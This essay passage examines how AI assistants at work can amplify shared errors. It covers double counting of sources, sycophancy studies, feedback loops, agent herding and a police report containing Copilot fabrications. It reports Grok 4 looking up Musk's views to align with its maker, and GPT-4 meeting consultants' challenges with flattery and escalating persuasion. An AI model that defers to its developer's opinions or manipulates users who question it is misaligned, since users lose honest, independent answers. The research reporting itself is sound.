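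The textbook result fits Kumar and Chopra's finding about "verified" sources. An assistant might likewise accept a claim more readily when the manager attributes it to the board than when it comes from a colleague in sales, even if the board and the colleague both took it from the same survey. But neither study varied the position of the user's employer, so these results don't show whether a model defers to the organization that deploys it.

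The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025) reported that Grok 4, a chatbot developed by Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched online for Musk's stance on an issue before giving its own. Users noticed this in July 2025. The chatbot had no official instruction to do so, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

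xAI explained that when a user asked Grok "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced this explanation on a blog, had suggested that the behavior was probably unintended. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and promised to fix the underlying model (Willison 2025).

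By xAI's account, Grok treated the company's ownership of it as a reason to adopt the company's views, though nobody had asked it to. A workplace assistant could do the same when a manager asks it to assess a discount, since its system prompt usually names the employer and it can search the employer's files. Still, Grok is a single case involving opinions on contested topics, and xAI was its developer, not a customer. A firm could check its own assistant by asking the same question under system prompts that differ only in the view they attribute to the leadership.

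### Whether the tests measure sycophancy, and what has improved

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that "sycophancy" describes behavior meant to win a person's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive it. Most checked whether a model changed its answer after a prompt such as "Are you sure?" or a made-up description of the user. A model might do this because it is easily confused or is reasonably adapting to the user. The paper recommends a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when no people take part in the evaluation.

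The objection is valid for much of the early work, including the tests by Sharma and colleagues. It applies less to the study by Cheng and colleagues and to the haystack study, which both measured effects on readers. Their results also suggest that asking employees whether their assistant flatters them would probably miss much of the harm, because people who call an affirming model "objective" haven't noticed the sycophancy.

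Some newer models do much better than the assistants of 2023. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rates of inappropriate agreement without a user profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Adding the profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The newest models tested also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released successors. Progress is uneven. GPT-5.1 didn't become more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it a memory of the user, but it had already excused the user in 41% of cases without one.

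A low score on these tests may not help the software firm much. Many of the tests use claims that the model can recognize as wrong, such as a poem attributed to the wrong author, but the model can't recognize the claim about price as wrong. If the manager offers the theory about price without evidence, a less sycophantic assistant might ask how the firm knows. But if the assistant searches the archive first, it will find five documents that support the manager, and agreeing will look like the accurate answer.

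## When agreement counts as independent confirmation

The product manager at the software firm now has a survey, five later documents and an assistant that all blame price. These look like seven independent sources, but the claim in the documents came from the survey, and the assistant got it from the documents. The manager can use probability theory to work out how strong such agreement is as evidence. In experiments, both people and language models have often given it too much weight.

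### What agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence for a claim only so far as it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1 and a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence should not change the odds.

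Suppose the manager starts at even odds that price is the main reason customers leave, and that a small survey is right about such questions 65% of the time, whichever answer is true. All the numbers for the firm are invented. If the survey points to price, the likelihood ratio is 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, which raises the odds from 1 to 1.86, a probability of 65%.

The five later documents should leave the probability at 65%. They repeat the survey's conclusion and would have done so whether or not it was correct, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the manager treats all six documents as separate surveys, the odds become 1.86⁶, or about 41, and the probability rises to about 98%. Treating reports that share a source as separate evidence is called double counting.

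Double counting also makes a belief harder to correct. Suppose the firm runs a second survey of the same quality that points to setup, which divides the odds by 1.86. A manager who counted the first survey once goes from 65% back to 50%, but one who counted it as six surveys only goes from 98% to 96%, and would need five more contrary surveys to get back to even odds.

Now the manager asks the assistant, which has the same documents. Suppose it would agree 95% of the time if price is the main reason and 90% of the time if it isn't. The rates differ slightly because, if setup were the real cause, the search might occasionally return a complaint about it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the manager's confidence should rise from 65% to about 66%. Given the same answer, a manager who mistakes the assistant for an independent expert who is right 85% of the time will use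 a ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, and end up at about 91%.

A good overall accuracy score doesn't justify the higher figure. The assistant might answer 85% of staff questions correctly, because most of them are about things like the leave policy, and still give the same answer about price whatever the truth is.

However, the manager should pay attention if this assistant ever disagrees. It would disagree 5% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 0.5. Disagreement would therefore lower the manager's confidence from 65% to 48%, whereas agreement would raise it by only one point. An employee who dismisses an occasional disagreement as a glitch is ignoring the assistant's more informative answer.

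### How many sources six documents make

The five documents may not be pure copies. The author of the sales guide might have started from the survey but also asked a few salespeople, in which case the guide adds a little evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for such cases, which they credit to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler:

Effective number of sources = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

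A group of *k* sources whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* counts as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) independent sources. Six sources count as six if *ρ* is 0, because they err independently, and as one if *ρ* is 1, because they always err together. Six documents with a *ρ* of 0.6 count as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5 sources.

Adding more documents hardly helps. With a *ρ* of 0.6, the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, however many the firm writes. Lowering the correlation helps much more, since six sources with a *ρ* of 0.1 count as four independent ones.

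*ρ* is the correlation between two sources' errors. A sales guide and a board presentation can have no sentence in common and still have a *ρ* close to 1, because both rely on the same survey and will both be wrong if the survey was wrong.

The formula assumes that each source estimates a quantity, that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that every pair of sources has the same correlation. None of these assumptions quite fits the firm, whose documents depend on one another to different degrees and make a claim that is either true or false.

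Shao and colleagues therefore worked out an exact version for yes-or-no reports. In their setup, a source forms a view that may be wrong, then issues several reports, each of which may garble that view. If each report is right 65% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.27 independent ones, with the second report adding 0.24 and the third only 0.03. The formula gives 1.36.

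The third adds so little because, with these numbers, the source itself is right about 69% of the time. More reports make it clearer what the source says, but they can't make the source more accurate. Starting from even odds, no number of agreeing reports from that source can justify more than about 69% confidence, which is only slightly more than the 65% that one report justifies and far from 98%.

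### How people count

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people correct for shared sources. Participants estimated an unknown number from four pieces of information. In one version, these were independent signals. In the other, participants saw one signal directly, and each of the other three pieces was the average of that signal and a new one.

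Suppose the four original signals are 10, 20, 20 and 20, and the best estimate is 17.5. A participant in the second version sees 10, 15, 15 and 15. Someone who knows how the reports were produced can recover the three 20s, but someone who just averages the four figures gets 13.75, which is too low because the 10 also went into each 15.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrected fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). According to their appendix, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones, with 47 people in each version. With higher stakes, the median was only slightly lower, at 0.65. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0, though scores still varied a lot.

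*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the arithmetic skills to find the right answer but approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the original signals changed their estimates a great deal.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar error with more natural material. Participants were about as confident in a conclusion when several texts relied on a single primary source as when each text relied on a different one, even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable.

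Neither study involved an AI assistant or a workplace. The manager's task is probably harder than the numerical one, because participants in that study could find out exactly how each report was made. An assistant's answer adds another step between the manager and the survey, and it may also include three links that look like three separate sources.

### How models count

The assistant may count the same evidence twice before the manager does. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The models had no prior knowledge of these people, and without supporting text they accepted at most 1% of the false claims. The researchers then added short reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted.

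| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 made the mistake of believing three copies of a report much more than one. Believing a single report isn't necessarily a mistake here, since the models had nothing else to go on and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed nearly every report when it saw only one copy, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. All four are older models, and Llama and phi4 are also small.

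The column with different wordings is the closest to the software firm, where each author rewrites the same paragraph for the quarterly review, the sales guide or the page for new hires. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim every time it saw three rewordings, although it had largely discounted identical copies. Different wording is reasonable evidence that two reporters worked separately, but it is weak evidence in a firm where everyone rewrites the same slide.

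The names on the reports mattered too. When all three identical reports came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Inside a firm, a claim that appears under finance, sales and the board could likewise look better supported than one that appears three times under sales, even though all three departments read the same survey. Schuster's finding that repetition can overturn a model's preference for credible sources is consistent with this.

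Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that exact repetition is a smaller problem than agreement between different messages. They gave models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer, sometimes proposing it twice. The models largely ignored an identical second message from the same tool, but a different message proposing the same answer did influence them, though less than the first message had.

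Models can also do much better when the text makes the origin of each report clear. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios that controlled who had observed something and who was only passing it on. Repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, by 2.0 percentage points. Adding a second speaker who relayed the same observation changed them by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 58.7. A separate observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in another part of the test, which arranged the evidence differently, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, so a model that does well on one such test may do badly on another.

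### How the search tool divides the evidence

The software around the model can also cause double counting. A retrieval system usually cuts long documents into passages, and *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests whether the cuts change how much a document counts. The researchers showed a model the same four 40-word passages from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four.

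Splitting one document into four records made four small open models favor its side of a question by an extra 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into a single record reduced those sources' influence by 9 to 32 points.

Some of this effect came from the headers and labels that go with extra records. In a stricter comparison, both versions had six slots with the same labels and total length, and only the number of filled slots differed. The effect was still positive in every case, but ranged from under 1 point to about 13. In another test, with invented products, the effect reversed for some models, and the order of the records sometimes mattered more than the grouping. The direction isn't guaranteed, so a firm would have to measure the effect on its own assistant.

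At the software firm, a forty-page board presentation might supply four passages to the prompt while a short support ticket supplies one, so the presentation could get more weight just because it is longer. Conversely, if the search tool merges forty tickets from forty customers into one record called "support tickets", the firm's best evidence about setup may count as a single complaint.

### Notes about where documents come from

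One obvious fix is to tell the model which documents share a source. Metales and colleagues tried this with a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note had little effect on Llama and phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims altogether (last column of their table).

Gemini's apparent success is partly an overreaction. A note that reduces three reports to one should return the model to its one-report rate of 64%. Instead, the rate fell to 0%, and the model also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources. When the researchers also allowed the answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it every time, which is a much more sensible response to a single unverified report.

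Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed notes that might have been wrong. It accepted all of the false claims that came in three different wordings, but only 36% when there was a note that they were rewrites of one story. A false note that identical copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. If a firm's assistant behaves like this, a mistaken "same source" label on the support tickets could lead it to reject a true claim about setup.

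A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 49% of the false claims with the table and 79% with the note, and Llama accepted 42% and 74%. The table made no real difference to phi4, which still accepted 88%.

A model can correctly report a fact about a source without using it to judge the source's claims. Zhang and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources had the better track record, then separately asked which source's claim to believe. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two track records never changed its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and changed its choice with every swap.

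They then tried to get three Qwen models to use what the models already knew. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the track records at first changed its choices by 1.0 percentage point. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised this effect to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a ledger, sorted by source, did not increase it further, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rule did not change the effect of track records but raised the effect of independent sources from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

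So a list of sources in the prompt may not be enough, and the assistant may also need instructions on how to use it. These experiments measured how much a model's choice moved, though, not whether it moved by the right amount. (Researchers have also trained models to use such information, which the next section covers.)

### Counting each source once

Shao and colleagues tested how the rule "count each source once" affects models' answers when the right answer is known exactly. They generated 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports apiece. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt included which reports came from which source, how reliable they were and how strongly their errors were correlated. The model then gave a probability, which the researchers compared with the exact one.

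Without any special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the puzzles. Double counting is not a problem for strong current models that have the full history of their evidence, at least in puzzles this small.

The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol did so, and their answers got worse whenever reports from the same source were less than perfectly correlated. The harm was greatest when those reports erred independently, because the models were then ignoring four of six useful reports. In that case, the average squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to missing the right probability by about 21 percentage points.

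Reports from the same source can err independently, because the label "source" is often loose. The software firm's tickets all come from one system, but each describes a different customer's attempt to set up the product. Suppose three independent tickets each have a 65% chance of pointing to the true cause, and all three point to setup. Starting from even odds, they together justify about 86% confidence that setup is the cause, while a model that counts the ticket system once would stop at 65%. An instruction meant to stop five documents from outweighing the tickets could therefore cause the model to give the tickets too little weight.

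Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation. The table compares its approximate weights with the exact ones, in units of one independent report, and shows how the instruction changed its average squared error.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight Haiku gave them | Change in error with the instruction |
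|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | −0.0302 |

The rule made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were nearly independent and better when they were close to copies. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, had been relying too much on the starting probability and too little on the reports. It rarely followed the rule exactly, but its answers still improved when the reports were independent. Checking whether a model obeys the rule would therefore be a misleading test of whether the rule is useful.

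Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note explaining that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. This did almost no harm to any of the four main models, with a worst loss of 0.0002. It also helped less with perfectly correlated reports, where the blunt rule worked best. There it reduced Haiku's error by 0.0027, about a tenth as much as the blunt rule did.

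The gentler note seems better for a firm that doesn't know how its documents relate to one another. The blunt rule makes sense when somebody has established that the documents are copies, but then removing the copies from the prompt would be simpler.

### An assistant that never saw the files

The manager would get a better check by asking a model that has no access to the firm's documents, because that model can't be repeating the survey. But its agreement is independent confirmation only if its errors don't depend on the survey's errors, and a model can make the same mistake as the firm without having read anything the firm wrote.

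Price is a popular explanation for losing customers, and the firm's leaders and the model may have learned it from the same business articles. Suppose that, with no documents, the model names price as the main reason 80% of the time when it is and 60% when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so the model's agreement should raise the manager's confidence from 65% to about 71%. That six-point rise is more than the one point from the assistant that had the files, but far less than the 26 points from a real expert.

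Agreement from a second model may not be independent confirmation, even if another company built it. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Correlated errors in large language models*, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differ.

Kawada and Kellis show that shared errors also cause trouble when a model judges someone else's claim. They asked each model an arithmetic problem many times to find its most common wrong answer. They then told the model that a user or a tool had proposed this answer, and compared its reaction with its reaction to other wrong answers about as far from the correct one.

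All nine models that took this test were more likely to accept their own typical mistake than the other wrong answers, although two of them accepted nearly everything. The difference was clearest in Gemma 4 31B, which accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Every model had already rated its typical mistake as more likely than the truth on at least 77% of the problems in the comparison, and outside agreement then pushed it further in the wrong direction. Two sources with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether the model tends to make the same errors.

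An organization's misconceptions may be errors of this kind, since they tend to be plausible. But arithmetic is very different from customer research, and nobody has run this test on a firm's beliefs.

The wording that introduces a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In the arithmetic tests, models more readily accepted a wrong answer when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" the same number, though nothing in the prompt proved that there was a calculator. The median difference across the nine models was about 18 percentage points. Kawada and Kellis point out that anyone who can write the text can claim this extra authority, and that a model can't reliably tell where a message came from by its wording. At the firm, an assistant may be more likely to accept "our research shows that customers leave over price" than "I think customers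 leave over price", even if the research is the same small survey, or there was no research.

### What company documents leave out

The models did best when the researchers told them where each report came from. Company documents seldom include this information. The sales guide gives price as the main reason without a source, so a reader can't tell whether its author copied the quarterly review, read the survey or talked to thirty customers.

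Even the best models lost some precision when they had less information. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with one of four verbal levels. Opus then matched the probability based on full information in 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with the figures. The models couldn't be expected to guess the missing numbers, and the researchers had also changed other conditions between the runs, so the drop isn't a failure. But these prompts still included the reliability of the reports and a complete map of who had the same source, and a folder of company documents contains neither.

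Liu and colleagues prove that if different histories can produce the same text, the text alone cannot always reveal which records share a source. This could easily happen at the firm, where the sentence "Most churn is about price" looks the same whether the head of sales took it from the review or concluded it from a dozen phone calls.

Software can detect some copies. Metales and colleagues compared short sequences of words and recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. They then treated a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, figures and quotations were new. This caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

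Removing copied reports worked on phi4, which had ignored a note about them. When researchers inserted claims into real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 14% of the rewritten false claims instead of 67%. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

The same test recognized only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add some names and figures when they rewrite a press release. Employees do the same when they turn a quarterly review into a pricing proposal. Any of the firm's five later documents that the test missed would look like a new source. If the test had a 17% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, it would recognize all five about once in 7,000 tries.

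Better clues usually lie outside the text. For news, Metales and colleagues suggest agency credits, ownership, publication timing, and errors or quotations shared by several reports. A firm could similarly check version histories, dates and authors. A shared error would be especially informative. If the survey report misprints 61% as 16% and three later documents also give 16%, their authors almost certainly didn't collect the figure themselves.

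Until someone traces the documents, the manager can still work out the range. If all five later documents are copies, the file supports 65% confidence, and if each rests on a separate survey of the same quality, it supports 98%. The assistant's agreement barely narrows that range, but asking the five authors how they knew might remove most of the uncertainty in an afternoon.

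## How an assistant's answers return as evidence

The product manager pastes the assistant's answer, "Price is the main reason customers leave," into the discount proposal without its links. Nothing in the proposal shows that software wrote the sentence. The manager saves the proposal to the shared drive, where the search index picks it up. A month later someone in marketing asks the assistant why customers leave, and it cites the proposal along with the older documents. The firm now has another document that repeats the claim, though it has gathered no new evidence.

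This cycle adds copies, so passages about price take up more of the ten places in the prompt. It also makes people more confident, which can happen without any new document if someone gets the same answer twice. Fewer people look for new evidence because the question seems settled.

The loss of new evidence probably does the most harm. Suppose a useless discount would cost the firm $200,000, and phoning enough former customers to learn why they left would cost $5,000. A manager who is 65% sure that price drove them away sees a 35% chance that the calls will save $200,000, so the calls are worth about $70,000. A manager who has counted the survey six times and is 98% sure values the calls at about $4,000 and doesn't make them. Deleting the extra documents later won't recover the evidence the calls would have provided.

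### Reports that only pass on other reports

A report that only relays an earlier one should leave a reader's belief unchanged. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to follow this rule. They measure belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

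Log-odds after a report = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

A relay has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ln(1) is 0, so it adds nothing.

In one of the paper's prompts, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report, measures nothing and also writes "open". The paper's formula gives Ava's report a likelihood ratio of (8 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or 3, which raises the probability to about 85%. Cleo's report should not change it. A reader who mistook Cleo's report for a second measurement as reliable as Ava's would raise it to 94%.

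The researchers generated 4,000 groups of prompts like this one. Within a group, some prompts added relays and others added new measurements. For comparison, they trained one version of each model only on the correct probabilities for some of the prompts. They trained the other version on those probabilities too, but also penalized it if its answer changed after a relay, changed by the wrong amount after a new measurement, or depended on the order of the reports.

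They then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous score, and measured how far the score drifted.

| Model | Average drift with ordinary training (log-odds) | Average drift with the relay rule (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.11 | 0.12 |

Starting from 50%, a drift of 1.01 would take the probability to 73%, and a drift of 0.09 would take it to 52%.

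A model could also avoid drift by ignoring every report. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared the models' responses to pairs of reports with the same author and result, one a relay and the other a new measurement. The models with ordinary training hardly distinguished the two. The difference in their responses was about 3% of the correct size for Qwen and 7% for Phi. With the relay rule, it was 78% for Qwen and 77% for Phi.

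The researchers also simulated people who pass on the model's answers. These people relay more when the model is confident and when they have come to trust it:

Confidence = |2 × probability − 1|

New trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × confidence

Number of relays = 1 + the smaller of 2 and (3 × new trust × confidence, rounded down)

Suppose trust starts at 0.8. If the model gives a probability of 60%, its confidence is 0.2, trust falls to 0.56, and one simulated person repeats the answer. If the model gives 95%, its confidence is 0.9, trust rises to 0.84, and three people repeat it.

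After three rounds with no new evidence, Qwen had drifted by an average of 1.33 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the relay rule. Phi had drifted by 1.10 and 0.10, respectively. When a real measurement then arrived, the models trained on the rule also responded by much closer to the right amount.

No real people took part, and trust followed a fixed formula. The prompts also supplied provenance, such as who had measured something and who had only read another report. The manager's proposal doesn't include provenance. Huang and colleagues point out that wrong labels would do harm, since a relayed report labeled as new would be counted twice and a new observation labeled as relayed would be lost. Stronger models may not need this training, since the best ones already counted correctly in the puzzles by Shao and colleagues.

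### A bias that comes back to people

People can also pick up a mistake from a model that learned it from other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one round of this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw brief displays of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the displays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that response 65% of the time.

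New participants then did the task with the model, first answering alone and then seeing its answer. Before they used the model, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, the rate for their first answers rose to an average of 56.3%, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same display, so they weren't just copying it.

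The bias didn't grow when Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people. The model had exaggerated it, apparently because the training answers were inconsistent. When the model was trained on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. When it was trained on random answers with the same tilt, it called every display sad, because the tilt was the only pattern to learn.

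People also changed their answer more often when the AI disagreed with them (33% of the time) than when another person did (11%). When the researchers presented another person's answers as an AI's, the rate was 32%, so most of the difference came from the AI label.

The first group's rate of "sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% after that. The model learned from all of the blocks together, so it passed on a bias that the group was already losing. An assistant that draws on a firm's old archive might likewise repeat the story about price after staff have started to doubt it.

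In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They believed an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two had about equal influence. As with flattery, asking employees how much the assistant has swayed them would probably miss much of its influence.

These were judgments about faces and dots, which people may hold less firmly than views about their customers. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the second group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing.

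### Asking the assistant to check itself

A careful manager might challenge the assistant before using its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who challenged GPT-4 in this way. Their task was to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

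*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, describes how a model responded when consultants questioned its recommendations. The model first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultants pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. It then used a growing mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, which probably includes those who did not try to validate the answers as well as the 72 who did.

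Sharma and colleagues saw the opposite, an assistant that gave in when challenged, but their questions had definite answers, and a choice between brands is much more open to argument. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, makes the related objection that the task may have had no correct answer, so defending the recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong. He also points out that the model dates from 2023. Walsh's article describes the model's tactics but gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in.

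Still, the study shows why challenging the assistant in the chat is a poor check. The manager gets more arguments about price but no new evidence, and may paste those arguments into the proposal. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which seems right. They also recommend using a separate AI to criticize the first one's answers, but an AI that reads the same five documents will probably accept the same mistake.

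### When a whole group gets stuck

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a mathematical model of the full cycle. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each person takes a new measurement, the AI combines everyone's beliefs, and each person updates on the result. People treat the AI's combined estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs.

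Two numbers describe trust. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The group settles on a false value if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The AI passes its confidence to each of the *N* − 1 people at strength λ₂, and each of them passes it back at strength λ₁. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, more confidence returns to the AI than left it. This recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later. If the product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and the group converges on the truth.

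With 100 employees, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold. But people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, as the paper notes, so a big firm won't necessarily pass it. Nobody has measured these weights in a real firm.

The researchers also simulated the cycle with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. It repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that only summarized what the group thought. On all four topics, the opinions eventually clustered near one end of the scale. The simulation involved opinions and introduced no new facts, so it doesn't show a false belief surviving contrary evidence.

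The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. If new versions of a model reinforce what people already think, users' messages should become less varied after each update. To test this, they extracted the concepts in the messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and measured how closely related those concepts were.

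On the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards at all three of the model updates they could test. Over the year, though, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

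The chat logs fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The method treats a sudden change in trend on the date of an update as the update's effect, because other influences usually change smoothly. But a new model could change what people ask for by being better at some tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the drops happened, and they call for randomized experiments. Less varied messages also don't show that people hold false beliefs.

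AI agents can produce a similar cycle without people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of those groups the most popular songs were listed first. The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs.

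When the counts were visible, recommendations moved away from what agents chose independently. On the paper's measure, the average shift was about nine times as large as in Music Lab when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, in the groups with popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later success better than their independent appeal did.

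People also followed the crowd in Music Lab, but in 15 of 16 groups their later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal. The AI groups did not consistently recover in this way. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Herding also fell when agents could read 12 songs instead of four.

The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard different songs and could sample as many as they liked. Each AI group also ran on a single model. But a company search tool that puts the most-cited documents first could plausibly give the software firm's original survey a similar early lead.

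### A football match that never happened

In 2025 a false AI output entered an official assessment by West Midlands Police, a British force. The force was preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and recommended keeping Maccabi's fans out. A safety advisory group for the city council agreed on 16 October. The false claim, that Maccabi had played West Ham in 2023, appeared in a police report for the group's next meeting on 24 October.

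No such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists the match among eight inaccuracies in the report. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, learned from an interviewee that it came from Microsoft Copilot.

The invented match can't have caused the ban, because the report came after the decision. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, cites confidential evidence that Copilot also produced some of the force's key claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. A police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, included information from an AI search. Senior officers later repeated false claims from Copilot to the advisory group and to Parliament.

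The claims soon became hard to trace. The chief constable first told the committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", then said that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. A correction naming Copilot as the source followed in January 2026, although people inside the force had known earlier.

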